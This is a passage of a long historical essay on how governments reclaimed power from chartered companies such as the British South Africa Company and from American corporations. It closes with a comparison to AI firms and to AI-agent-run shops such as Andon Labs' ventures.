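The settlers soon became the company's main opponents. From 1902 they argued in the legislative council that the company should pay tax on its land and minerals. The company responded by moving its land sale receipts from its public accounts to its commercial ones. In April 1914 the council resolved that the unsold land had never belonged to the company. The government referred the dispute to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for the colonies, which reported in July 1918.

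The company based its claim to the unsold land partly on a concession it had bought from Eduard Lippert, a German financier. In 1891 Lobengula had given Lippert the right to allot land to settlers. The judges found that the concession let Lippert grant land in the king's name but gave him no land of his own, and that the company had never followed the concession's terms. The company also cited its long occupation of the country, but the judges answered that it had occupied the land as the Crown's administrator. Any conquest by a British company was made for the Crown, so the unsold land belonged to the Crown.

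Sympathisers in Britain paid for lawyers to argue that the land still belonged to the Africans who had always lived on it. The judges doubted that Ndebele customs amounted to private ownership, and described some peoples as too "low in the scale of social organization" to have such rights. They concluded that "whoever now owns the unalienated lands, the natives do not." Even if Africans had owned the land, they reasoned, the Crown had ended their rights by setting up the new system after the conquest, because African ownership would have been incompatible with white settlement, the purpose of the whole enterprise.

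The company lost the land but won a right to repayment. In law, an agent who has to spend his own money on his employer's business can normally claim it back. The company had covered Southern Rhodesia's deficits for years, and nothing in the 1894 agreement excluded such a claim. While it governed, it could recover the money by selling land. If the Crown removed it, the Crown had to ensure it was repaid. The Privy Council remarked that "a single sentence" could have settled the matter in 1894, when nobody yet knew what the country was worth.

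### Handover to the settlers and the Crown

The British South Africa Company claimed almost £7.9 million plus interest. A commission under Lord Cave allowed £4,435,225 and no interest, according to The Spectator (1921). By then the company was keen to give up governing, since it had never paid a dividend while doing so.

The settlers could choose what would replace company rule. Ministers had agreed during the war that the legislative council could ask for self-government at any time, without waiting for the charter's next ten-year review. In a 1922 referendum, voters chose self-government over joining South Africa by 8,774 to 5,989. Almost all the voters were white, although the country had about 900,000 Africans and fewer than 40,000 Europeans.

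Southern Rhodesia became self-governing on 1 October 1923. Britain paid the company £3,750,000 and recovered £2 million from the new colony (Hansard (1923)). In 1898 the Colonial Office had refused to let the company turn its deficits into a public debt for the colony, but now the colony's taxpayers, including Africans who had no say in the matter, had to cover more than half the payment. Britain also dropped its claim to about £1.9 million it had lent the company for military costs during the First World War.

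The Colonial Office took over Northern Rhodesia on 1 April 1924. The company had spent little there, and Machingaidze writes in *Company rule and agricultural development* that it long treated the territory as a reservoir of labour for the south. Both handovers left the African majority without power, which went to the Crown in the north and to the settlers in the south. The settlers soon passed laws reserving about half the land for whites.

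The British South Africa Company kept its mineral rights in both territories, which had brought in £129,000 in the previous financial year (The Spectator (1923)). Southern Rhodesia bought the rights in its territory for £2 million in 1933. The northern rights became far more valuable because mining companies began to develop huge copper deposits there in the late 1920s. They had to pay the company a royalty on every ton, and the company no longer had to spend any of this income on government.

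The British South Africa Company's title to the copper was doubtful because it rested on concessions that company agents had obtained from African rulers in the 1890s, partly by pretending to speak for the British government. In 1921 an official committee wanted the Privy Council to examine the company's northern land claims as well, but ministers preferred to negotiate one settlement for everything. As with the Hudson's Bay Company, negotiating spared the government a lawsuit and left the company with rights that no court had tested.

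Northern Rhodesia's African leaders challenged those rights shortly before the country became independent as Zambia. The company gave up the rights on independence day, 24 October 1964. It received £2 million from Britain and £2 million from Zambia, both paid "ex gratia", meaning that neither government admitted owing the company anything (Hansard (1964)).

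## Dartmouth College and general incorporation: how charters became harder to revoke and easier to get

The British Parliament could have annulled any of its companies' charters without compensation, but ministers usually paid because they thought confiscation unfair or politically damaging. American states had less freedom after 1819, when the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not alter a private corporation's charter without the corporation's consent unless the state had reserved that power. Legislatures soon learned to reserve it in every new charter. Over the same century, however, they stopped granting charters one at a time, and so lost most of their chances to bargain with a company over what it could do and for how long.

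### New Hampshire's attempt to remake a college

Dartmouth College grew out of a charity school for Native Americans that Eleazar Wheelock, a minister, opened in about 1754. He raised money for the school in England, and in 1769 George III granted a charter for a college in New Hampshire. The charter created a corporation of twelve trustees, who would choose their own successors forever. Wheelock became president and could name his successor in his will.

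Eleazar Wheelock, Dartmouth's founder, named his son John to succeed him as president. John dominated the college until he fell out with the trustees, who removed him in 1815 (O'Kelley 2021, *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About*). His efforts to get the job back drew in the state legislature. In June 1816 it renamed the college Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees to 21 and let the governor and his council appoint the nine new ones. It also created a board of 25 overseers, who could veto senior appointments, salaries and new buildings. The new trustees made John president again, but the old ones refused to recognise them. For a time two institutions, each with its own teachers and students, claimed to be the real Dartmouth.

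Legislatures had already meddled with the boards of Harvard, Yale and several other colleges. According to HistPhil's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (2019), the Dartmouth trustees were unusual in fighting all the way to the Supreme Court. They sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, who had sided with the university and kept the charter, the seal and the account books. New Hampshire's highest court ruled against them in 1817, reasoning that the college was a public institution and the legislature was therefore free to reorganise it.

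### Why the court treated a charter as a contract

The US Constitution forbids states from passing any law "impairing the obligation of contracts". In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, decided on 2 February 1819, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to one that the college's charter was a contract and that New Hampshire had broken it.

Chief Justice John Marshall first had to show that the college was not part of the government. He pointed out that private donors had supplied its money and that teaching the young did not turn a teacher into a public official. He defined a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with only the properties its charter gave it, so people who received such a charter from the state were no more part of the government than a private tutor was.

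It was harder to say whose contract the state had broken. The donors had given their money away, future students had no rights yet, and the trustees had no financial stake in the college. Marshall answered that the donors had relied on a promise that trustees of the founder's choosing would always run the college, and that the corporation now represented both donors and students. The Crown had received a useful college in return, so it could not later demand control as well. New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations at independence. In Marshall's view, the state had taken full control of the college by having the governor appoint new trustees and overseers.

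Marshall conceded that none of this would have bound Parliament. If it had annulled the charter as soon as the donors had paid, everyone would have called that perfidy, but its power to do so was "not questioned". New Hampshire differed only because it was subject to the Constitution.

Marshall also made an exception for charters that were "a grant of political power" or created a body to help administer the government. Legislatures could change these as they pleased. An American East India Company could therefore have used the Dartmouth ruling to protect its ships and warehouses, but probably not its courts or its taxes. Parliament made a similar distinction without any such rule when it paid the real Company's shareholders for their commercial property but did not charge the Crown for the right to govern India.

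Courts could still end a private corporation for misconduct. The Supreme Court had described forfeiture for misuse, enforced by quo warranto, as "a tacit condition" of every private corporation's charter. The published report of the Dartmouth case quotes that earlier judgment.

### How states kept the power to amend

Justice Joseph Story agreed with Marshall but wrote a separate opinion telling legislatures how to avoid the problem in future. If they wanted authority over a corporation's powers, he wrote, "it must be reserved in the grant". He cited a Massachusetts court that had already made the same exception in 1806.

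Historians disagree about how much the ruling achieved. Levy, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)*, calls it a boon to corporate capitalism and notes that the court has never overruled it. HistPhil denies that it limited state governments and cites Story's opinion. Levy's view fits the charters that already existed in 1819, since many did not reserve the state's power to change them and the states could not add such a clause afterwards. HistPhil's view is more accurate for corporations formed since about 1830, because legislatures followed Story's advice to reserve that power.

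At first, state legislatures reserved the power to alter or repeal charters by adding a clause to individual charters, so a company with enough political allies could get the clause left out. New York dealt with this in the late 1820s by making every future charter subject to alteration, suspension or repeal, and Massachusetts passed a similar law in 1831. Many states later put the rule in their constitutions, which kept friendly legislatures from bargaining it away.

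Massachusetts used its reserved power in 1872 against the Marginal Freight Railway Company, which ran goods wagons through the streets of Boston. The legislature repealed the company's charter and created a new company, which could take over the old one's tracks if it paid for them. A shareholder sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal ten years later. It reasoned that the old company had lost its legal existence and its right to use the streets, but that its shareholders and creditors kept their rights to the value of its property. A state with a reserved power could therefore revoke a privilege without compensation, as long as it did not take the assets too.

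### Charles River Bridge: no monopoly by implication

A legislature without a reserved power could sometimes make a charter worthless instead of repealing it. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown, and it later extended the company's right to collect tolls to seventy years. The bridge was very profitable, which people who had to use it resented. In 1828 the legislature chartered a second bridge, the Warren Bridge, a short walk away. Its owners could charge tolls for at most six years, after which crossing would be free. The old bridge then lost nearly all its traffic.

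The Charles River Bridge company argued that its right to collect tolls was worthless if the state could open a free bridge nearby, so its charter must have implied a promise not to. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1837 by four votes to three. Roger Taney, who had succeeded Marshall as chief justice, held that a company receives only what its charter plainly grants, and that courts should settle any doubt in the public's favour. He also warned that if every old turnpike company had an unwritten monopoly on its route, each one could demand payment before a railway opened beside it.

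Story dissented, arguing that the investors of 1785 had taken a real risk and that nobody would finance another bridge if the state could ruin the last one as soon as it became profitable. His fear seems exaggerated, because American railways went on to raise enormous sums. Promoters could also still ask for an explicit monopoly, like the one the Camden and Amboy Railroad had already obtained from New Jersey for the route between New York and Philadelphia.

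### The Second Bank: control by refusing to renew

Congress chartered few corporations, and it controlled the most powerful of them by limiting its charter to twenty years. This was the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress created in 1816 with capital of $35 million. The federal government owned a fifth of the shares and appointed five of the 25 directors. The Bank held the government's deposits, and it could restrain smaller banks by collecting their notes and demanding payment in coin. Although it had private shareholders and never ruled territory, it did much of what a central bank does now.

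The Bank also had political allies. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, lent money to congressmen and newspaper editors. Senator Daniel Webster, who had argued Dartmouth's case in the Supreme Court, defended the Bank in the Senate while it employed him as a lawyer. In December 1833 he wrote to Biddle to complain that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual".

Biddle applied for a new charter in January 1832, four years early. He was betting that President Andrew Jackson, who distrusted the Bank, would not dare to veto it in an election year. Both houses of Congress passed the renewal, but Jackson vetoed it in July. The Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him, and Jackson won re-election easily.

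The Bank still had more than three years left, and the conflict did the most damage in that time. In 1833 Jackson decided to stop placing federal money in the Bank. His Treasury secretary refused to give the order, so Jackson dismissed him and appointed Taney, who gave it. Biddle responded by sharply cutting the Bank's lending, partly because it was losing deposits and partly to show that the country could not manage without it. Businesses failed, and many people concluded that Jackson had been right about the Bank's power. A company that knows when its privileges will end can do a lot of damage before then, especially if it thinks this might change the government's mind.

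The federal charter expired in March 1836. Pennsylvania had already sold the Bank a state charter, so the same corporation, with the same president, continued as a state bank until it failed in 1841. Historians still argue about how much the loss of the Second Bank contributed to the financial panic of 1837. The United States did not create another central bank until 1913.

### Incorporation for everyone

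Jackson's supporters disliked special charters in general, because a legislature could sell the privileges it granted. Some wanted fewer corporations, but the more popular solution was to let anyone form one.

New York had already tried this on a small scale in 1811, when trade with Britain was breaking down and the state wanted its own factories. An Act that year let any five people form a company by filing a certificate, without asking the legislature for a charter. It kept the older limits on a company's purpose, size and life. A company could make only textiles, glass, metal goods and a few other products, raise up to $100,000, and last twenty years. Other states followed with wider laws, and in 1846 New York's constitution barred the legislature from granting special charters to businesses except where a general law would not do.

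Until 1844, a British business needed a royal charter or its own Act of Parliament to become a corporation. The Joint Stock Companies Act of that year let companies register instead, but shareholders still had to pay a registered company's debts if it failed. In 1855 Parliament introduced limited liability for companies that met certain conditions, so their shareholders could lose only what they had agreed to put in. From 1856 any seven people could form a limited company by signing a short document and registering it.

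General incorporation largely ended the trade in charters. People no longer had to bribe a legislator or flatter a minister to start a cotton mill, and firms could no longer keep out competitors by blocking their charters. These were large gains, but governments also gradually lost three kinds of control that the old system had given them.

Limits on a company's purposes weakened first. Early registered companies had to state what business they would do, and courts held them to it. In 1875 the House of Lords refused to enforce an English railway-carriage maker's contract to finance a railway in Belgium because it fell outside the company's stated purposes. The judges held that even the shareholders' unanimous consent could not have made the contract valid. Company lawyers responded by listing every business they could think of. Legislatures eventually let companies form for any lawful purpose.

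By the end of the nineteenth century, the most permissive American states also let a company last for ever unless its founders chose otherwise. Without an expiry date, a company had no renewal to negotiate, so those states lost a chance to bargain with it. Parliament had taken the East India Company's trade from it at two renewals, and the Dutch state had at least made the VOC pay for its renewals.

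Legislatures still have the reserved power, which in law is broader than any power the Crown held over the Hudson's Bay Company. But to use it, a legislature usually has to change the rules for every corporation in the state at once, which unites them against the change. Governments recovered some of the lost control through licences. Banks, insurers and broadcasters, unlike most other firms, still need specific permission to do business, and the authority that issues it can attach conditions, refuse to renew it or revoke it.

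### The sugar trust and Standard Oil

In the 1880s, competing companies in several industries combined into trusts. Shareholders gave their shares to a small group of trustees in exchange for certificates, and the trustees ran the companies as one, though each company continued to exist on paper. State attorneys general challenged the arrangement with quo warranto suits, arguing that a company that let outsiders run it had misused its charter.

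New York sued the North River Sugar Refining Company, one of the smaller members of a trust that included most of the country's sugar refiners. In 1890 the state's highest court held that the company had forfeited its charter by giving up control of its own affairs to join what was in effect a partnership of corporations, which the law did not allow. Within months the other refiners reorganised as a single New Jersey company, American Sugar Refining. It soon bought its main rivals in Philadelphia, and then controlled about 98 per cent of American refining capacity.

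Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1890. Two years later the state's supreme court ruled for him and ordered the company to stop taking part in the Standard Oil trust. It did not dissolve the company, because a suit to revoke a charter had to begin within five years of the offence and the trust agreement dated from 1882. The trustees announced that they would wind up the trust, but they did so slowly, and by 1899 they had gathered the business under Standard Oil of New Jersey. The U.S. Supreme Court broke up that company in 1911 under the Sherman Act, a federal competition law.

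Both states proved their case, but the combinations ended up with a simpler structure than before. Quo warranto could be used against a company or an agreement, but not against the refineries' owners, who were free to put the same assets into another corporation elsewhere.

### New Jersey, then Delaware

New Jersey had made this possible. From 1889 it let its corporations own shares in other corporations, which most states forbade or restricted. One New Jersey company could therefore hold all the others without a trust. In 1896 the state loosened its law further. It charged modest incorporation fees and a yearly tax, and so many firms incorporated there that it was able to pay off its debt.

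A company could use New Jersey's corporate law without moving its factories there, because American courts apply the law of the state where a firm is incorporated to its internal affairs, such as directors' powers and shareholders' rights, wherever it does business. Ohio could in theory shut out a New Jersey corporation, but it could not stop the firm from selling goods across state lines, and expelling a large employer would have hurt Ohio more than the firm.

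Texas expelled Waters-Pierce, an oil company tied to Standard Oil, in 1900 for breaking the state's competition law. The company reorganised under the same name, falsely swore that it had left the Standard Oil combination and received a new permit. In 1909 Texas collected about $1.8 million in penalties and expelled it again.

In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey's governor and the president-elect, persuaded the state legislature to ban most holding companies and tighten the law on monopolies. Firms began to incorporate in Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier law in 1899. New Jersey repealed most of Wilson's changes within a few years, but the incorporation business did not come back.

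About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are now Delaware corporations, and the state depends on keeping them because their fees and taxes are one of its main sources of income. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2024, the company moved its incorporation to Texas, and a few others left or threatened to. In 2025 the Delaware legislature made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a company's controlling owner.

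Legal scholars have argued for fifty years about whether this competition is harmful. William Cary, a former chairman of the federal securities regulator, called it a "race for the bottom" in 1974, because managers choose where to incorporate and will choose a state that protects them. Ralph Winter replied that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed firm, so managers had good reason to pick a state with sound law. Winter's argument is reasonable for shareholders but much weaker for everyone else, since investors have no reason to pay less for a firm's shares because it chose a state that is unlikely to punish harm to outsiders. When the federal government let the Second Bank's charter lapse, the bank had already obtained a new one from Pennsylvania. By 1900 any firm could get a new charter from another state by paying a filing fee.

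### How rarely states dissolve large firms

American states still dissolve huge numbers of corporations, but nearly always for failing to file a report or pay a fee. An official does this without going to court, most of the firms are small or already inactive, and a firm that pays what it owes can usually be reinstated. State attorneys general can also ask a court to dissolve a corporation that obtained its charter by fraud or abused its legal powers, but they almost never do this to a large business. When activists petitioned California in 1998 to revoke the charter of the oil company Unocal, the attorney general refused within days.

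Prosecutors have more precise remedies than dissolution. Dissolving a large company harms employees, customers and creditors who did nothing wrong, whereas a fine falls on its shareholders and a court can remove the managers responsible. In September 2023, a New York judge found fraud in Donald Trump's business and ordered the cancellation of its companies' state certificates. Five months later he withdrew the order and relied on outside supervision instead. After 1688, English courts had similarly begun to remove individual mayors instead of revoking their towns' charters.

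The most serious recent attempt to dissolve a large organisation was against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a non-profit gun-rights group chartered in New York in 1871. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve it, accusing its leaders of diverting money to themselves and their friends and costing the association more than $64 million in three years. In January 2021 the NRA, though solvent, filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would reincorporate there. A federal bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing that May, finding that the NRA had made it to gain an unfair advantage in the New York lawsuit.

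The NRA therefore had to face the New York court, but in March 2022 the judge, Joel Cohen, threw out the request for dissolution. He reasoned that if the accusations were true, the victims were the NRA and its members, and closing the association would hurt them again. He found that James had not shown the kind of public harm that could justify what he called the "corporate death penalty". He was also concerned about the members' freedom to speak and organise. The rest of the case went ahead, and in 2024 a jury ordered Wayne LaPierre, who had run the NRA for three decades, to repay more than $4 million. Cohen barred him from working for it for ten years.

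Montana's voters tried to use the reserved power in November 2026 by approving Initiative No. 194. It denies corporations the power to spend money on elections and takes limited liability and other privileges from any that do so (Montana Secretary of State, *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*). Opponents sued in federal court on election night (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The case was still open in late November, and the state's attorney general was refusing to defend the law (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*).

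## What allowed states to reclaim power: the cases compared

American states almost never dissolve a large business, but European states ended the governing powers of all seven chartered companies, using different methods and paying very different prices.

| Company | State's leverage | What prompted action | Instrument | Cost | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Members and records in London; a colony short of supplies | Deaths and debt | Court judgment | No payment | Nothing |
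| Massachusetts Bay | English courts; later, a divided colony | An official's complaints | Court judgment | No payment, but a revolt in 1689 | An elected assembly under a new charter |
| East India | Expiring privileges; need for loans | Near-bankruptcy in 1772; rebellion in 1857 | Acts of Parliament | £630,000 a year, then £12 million, from Indian revenue | Its dividend until 1874 |
| VOC | Charter renewals; loans | Insolvency, then revolution | Dismissal of directors; expiry | Well over 100 million guilders of debt | Nothing |
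| Hudson's Bay | Doubts about its charter | American expansion | Negotiated surrender | £300,000 and one-twentieth of the fertile belt | Trade, posts and land |
| Royal Niger | Crown's right to revoke the charter | Rivalry with France | Revocation with payment | £865,000 | Trade and half of some mineral royalties |
| British South Africa | Charter reviews from 1914; Crown ownership of land | Settlers' demand for self-government | Negotiated handover | £3.75 million, partly from the new colony | Mineral rights |

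The companies that lost in court or went bankrupt received no payment. The other four each kept a source of income after they stopped governing, in some cases for decades.

### How long it took

The figures below measure delay from when a company began to rule a substantial territory or settlement, not from the date of its charter, because several companies governed almost nobody at first. "First control" is when the state put its own people in charge of some part of the company's management, government or defence.

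| Company | Began to govern | First control | Takeover | Years to first control | Years to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1609 | 1623 | 1624 | 14 | 15 |
| Massachusetts Bay | 1630 | 1686 | 1686 | 56 | 56 |
| East India | 1765 | 1773 | 1858 | 8 | 93 |
| VOC | 1621 | mid-1780s | 1796 | about 165 | 175 |
| Hudson's Bay | 1812 | 1870 | 1870 | 58 | 58 |
| Royal Niger | 1886 | 1897 | 1900 | 11 | nearly 14 |
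| British South Africa | 1890 | 1896 | 1923 | 6 | 33 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The East India Company ruled Bombay from 1669, which would make its delay 189 years. The controls of 1773 worked so badly that the first effective ones may date from 1784. The Hudson's Bay Company nominally held its powers for 200 years.

Even so, four of the seven states had some control within fourteen years. Full takeover usually took much longer, partly because limited control made it seem less urgent. After 1784, for example, British ministers had little reason to abolish a company that already took their orders.

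### Seven conditions that helped

Reclaiming was easier when:

- the company regularly needed a renewal or a rescue
- its directors, shareholders and property were within the state's reach
- it had rivals at home
- its staff and soldiers could change employer
- the state had superior force
- a crisis made delay costly
- compensation could buy the company's consent

Each of these was missing or weak in at least one case.

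The Hudson's Bay Company had a perpetual charter and did not need public money, so it could wait for a good offer. The East India Company, by contrast, had to give something up at nearly every renewal. A renewal date helps a government regain control only if it wants control more than money. The Dutch state could have reformed the VOC at any renewal, but it usually preferred a payment. Britain also borrowed from the East India Company, a habit Ilbert traces back to Cromwell. The Dutch had paid £85,000 in compensation for killing English merchants at Amboyna and shutting the Company out of the Spice Islands. Cromwell borrowed £59,000 of this money for the state, and later granted the Company a new charter.

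The leaders of Massachusetts were in America, out of the Crown's reach. The VOC's directors lived in Dutch cities, but they also helped govern those cities. Thomson (1994), in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, a study of how states ended private violence overseas, quotes a 1622 pamphlet in which shareholders complained that whether they went to the city magistrates, the admiralties or the States General, they found the directors sitting there. For a state to reclaim power, the directors therefore have to be within reach of a government they do not control.

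The VOC also had few rivals at home. Thomson notes that the merger of 1602 took in every important merchant with an interest in the Asian trade, which left only small shareholders to object. The East India Company had many more enemies, but they often wanted its privileges for themselves. In 1691 the Commons resolved that a joint-stock company with extensive privileges should run the trade, so the dispute was mainly about who would own that company. When Parliament created a rival in 1698, the old company subscribed £315,000 of the new company's £2 million capital, according to Ilbert, and the two soon merged.

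Company officials in India and Batavia went to work for the states that took over. Canada inherited hardly any officials from the Hudson's Bay Company and had to negotiate with the Métis of Red River instead.

The cases provide the least evidence about superior force, because none of the seven companies fought the state that had chartered it. The armed resistance came from settlers, in Boston in 1689 and at Red River in 1869. Britain did not clearly have superior force in India, where the Company's army was for a time larger than the British army. Ministers could still direct the Company's army, probably because its officers were British subjects who expected to retire to Britain, and because the Royal Navy controlled the route home. They were less successful at taking that army over, as the near-mutiny of its officers in the 1790s showed.

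Most takeovers followed a crisis, but Parliament ended the East India Company's trade in 1833 without one, because the company's privileges were about to expire. A crisis can also protect a company, as it did after the Jameson Raid, when revoking the British South Africa Company's charter would have left Britain to pay for a war in Rhodesia.

States took powers without compensation from the Virginia Company and the VOC, which had no money left to resist. They nearly always compensated solvent companies, even when the law did not require it. The Crown was free to revoke the Royal Niger Company's charter, but in April 1898, more than a year before the two sides agreed terms, Hicks Beach told the Commons that revocation would require "proper compensation" (Hansard). This is unlikely to have helped ministers bargain. One MP later complained that the company was getting back its whole capital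 plus £100,000, and that a member of the government owned shares in it (Hansard).

No single condition was present in every case. The state's reach over people who could bind the company was probably the most necessary. The state lacked that reach in Massachusetts and the Dutch Republic, and the companies kept their powers for 56 years in the first case and 175 in the second. Reach was not enough by itself, since the Hudson's Bay Company's directors were in London all along, but ministers did not want to govern its territory.

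### Why company rule declined

Phillips and Sharman argue that the companies eventually could not both govern and make a profit. For about 150 years, distance protected them from the worst of Europe's wars, and strong local rulers such as the Mughals kept order around them. Both protections weakened in the mid-eighteenth century. The companies then needed large armies and had to tax land to pay for them, but the cost of ruling outgrew the revenue.

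European states were meanwhile getting better at governing from a distance. They began to use salaried officials chosen by examination, and their navies suppressed the pirates who had given merchants a reason to arm themselves. People came to expect private companies to pursue profit and only states to govern. Phillips and Sharman say this made company-states unworkable but not unthinkable, since governments tried them again in the 1880s.

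This explains well why the VOC collapsed and why the British South Africa Company was glad to stop governing. It explains the timing less well, since the East India Company could not cover its expenses in 1772 yet governed for another 86 years.

Thomson gives more weight to pressure from other countries. She finds that states never agreed on a general ban on companies with armies, but dealt with each company separately when it caused trouble abroad. In India, it was unclear whether the Company, the Crown or the Mughal emperor was sovereign. Cornwallis complained in 1786 that because of this "many difficulties arise in all negotiations with foreign nations". France and the Netherlands first recognised British sovereignty there in 1814, a year after Parliament asserted it. The United States ended a trade treaty with Canada in the mid-1860s, and in 1866 Irish nationalists based in the United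 States raided across the border. Neither the Hudson's Bay Company nor the Canadian provinces could defend the west alone.

Thomson's account fits the Royal Niger Company best, because Hicks Beach gave rivalry with France as the main reason for buying it out (Hansard). But she goes too far in denying that domestic politics drove the change. British merchants did much more than foreign governments to end the East India Company's monopolies, and the Virginia Company fell because of its own debts and quarrels. Strang (1994), reviewing her book, adds that she leaves implicit how much states had increased their capacity to wage war. A state that could not replace a company's army would have had to tolerate the trouble the company caused.

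In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava argues that the East India Company's claim to hold power in its own right made British politicians treat it as a rival sovereign as well as a bad ruler. This helps explain the anger in the debates of 1773 and at Hastings's trial, but not why North avoided settling who owned Bengal or why Parliament waited until 1858 to take over. The Royal Niger Company lost its powers within fourteen years without making any comparable claim against the Crown.

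Ilbert's simpler rule is that when a chartered company governs territory on a large scale, the state is "soon compelled to accept financial responsibility for its proceedings" and to control it directly. He had in mind the East India Company, which asked for public money seven years after it received the diwani.

The rule also holds for both African companies, which needed British troops within about ten years. Massachusetts and the Hudson's Bay Company are not really exceptions, because they ruled few people and cost the state little. The VOC is a serious exception, since it ruled for more than a century and a half before the state had to rescue it. For a long time it made enough money to pay for its own wars, and later it could borrow.

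Ilbert's rule is the best guide to when a state will first step in, but it doesn't predict when company rule will end. Phillips and Sharman explain its end better, because a company that loses money by governing has little reason to fight for the right to govern.

### The companies that never became powerful

Historians study these seven companies because they became powerful or left good records. Most chartered companies did neither, and including them changes the picture.

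Ilbert describes two chartered companies, the Russia Company and the Levant Company, that traded with Russia and Turkey before the East India Company existed. In the seventeenth century Parliament made both admit new members on easy terms, which destroyed the value of their monopolies. He recalls Adam Smith's remark that the highest praise such a company could earn was to be "merely useless". The Levant Company closed in 1825, and by the early twentieth century the Russia Company was mostly a charity that paid for English chaplains. Parliament had dealt with them with little difficulty because it acted before either had an army or a province to defend.

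Other companies failed without Parliament intervening. Phillips and Sharman describe a Portuguese company for Brazil whose investors, Jewish converts to Christianity, put in money under threat of the Inquisition and received one dividend. The Dutch West India Company went bankrupt in 1674, and the state took over its successor in 1792. Several of the companies that European states chartered in the 1880s collapsed within a few years. A government that charters a company is therefore much more likely to get a commercial failure than another East India Company.

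The success of the takeovers is also less certain than it looks, because all seven companies lost their powers and we have none that kept them to compare. The best substitutes are failed attempts to take a company's powers away, such as the first suit against Massachusetts and Fox's Bill.

Massachusetts is also a doubtful success, because the government that the company founded outlasted the king's authority over it. The Crown took back the colony's charter but had to grant another in 1691. Ilbert notes that the main provisions of the 1691 charter passed into the state's constitution of 1780, which was adopted after the colony had left the British Empire and is still in force.

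### Authority recovered, people unprotected

A state could recover its authority without improving life for the people a company had ruled. Indian taxpayers and Javanese farmers bore much of the cost of two of the takeovers, and the handover in Southern Rhodesia gave power to white settlers.

Sometimes things got worse when a company lost its privileges. *Parting Companies*, a comparison of the East India and Royal African Companies, describes how both faced attacks on their monopolies after the revolution of 1688. The East India Company survived, but the Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic, was ruined. Private traders then greatly expanded the slave trade, with little state oversight.

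The people under company rule did better when they could obstruct what the company or the state wanted, as the Métis did at Red River. Around 1700, when English pirates were attacking Indian ships, the Mughal emperor held the East India Company responsible and made it protect the ships. Thomson shows that the Company then pressed the British government to act against the pirates. The emperor could force the Company to act because it still needed his permission to trade. Sixty years later, the Company had its own army in Bengal, and his successor depended on the Company for money.

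## How far AI companies and AI-run entities resemble chartered companies

Writers who compare AI with the East India Company usually mean the large firms that develop or sell AI. Those firms have directors, shareholders and employees, as the chartered companies did, and a government can put pressure on all of them. An AI-run entity might have no such people, or only people who never make an important decision. AI companies also already have great wealth and political influence, whereas the organisations that AI systems run are still about the size of a corner shop.

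### Dalrymple's warning about technology firms

In a 2026 New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, William Dalrymple argues that the largest technology firms are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company at its height. He writes that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has a market value of more than $5 trillion, roughly Germany's annual output, and that Apple's market value exceeds Britain's output. These comparisons exaggerate the firms' size, because a market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while a country's output covers a single year. Annual spending is a better measure. Dalrymple reports that by the end of the eighteenth century the Company was spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain, equal to a quarter of the government's own spending. No technology firm's spending comes close to that share of the American federal budget.

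Dalrymple's evidence on war is stronger. After Russian strikes destroyed Ukraine's communications networks in 2022, its forces relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service, to control drones and direct artillery. Elon Musk, who runs Starlink's owner, SpaceX, declined to provide coverage near Crimea that year, which reportedly caused a Ukrainian naval drone attack to fail. Dalrymple compares this to the Company's directors choosing which Indian rulers to fight. Musk had more control in one respect, since the directors often learned of a war months after it had started. Starlink is not an AI system, but AI companies are also moving into military work. The Pentagon has given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

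The firms also spend heavily on politics. The biggest spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections. Common Dreams reports that groups working for cryptocurrency, AI and pro-Israel donors had together spent more than $180 million on the 2026 midterms, a total that does not show how much came from AI.

Dalrymple acknowledges that technology firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, and he concludes that "states can master corporations" and that governments lack only the political nerve to do it. One of his examples is China, where Jack Ma, co-founder of the technology group Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in 2020. Within days the authorities stopped the stock market flotation of Ma's finance company, Ant Group, and they later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion.

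The chartered companies' history supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Fox showed plenty of nerve in 1783 but lost both his bill and his office. North got his terms in 1773 because the Company needed a loan, and Parliament ended the monopolies when they were about to expire. Ant likewise needed official permission to sell its shares. Governments have usually succeeded when a company needed something from them, and nerve has made much less difference when the company needed nothing.

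### Businesses that AI systems run

Much of the public evidence on AI-run businesses comes from Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents money and a business to manage. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks using software such as email and web browsers. In 2025 Andon Labs helped Anthropic put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic admits that this agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. A second phase used newer models and added another agent as chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, although overall results were mixed.

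Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, claims that its agents run real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The San Francisco agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

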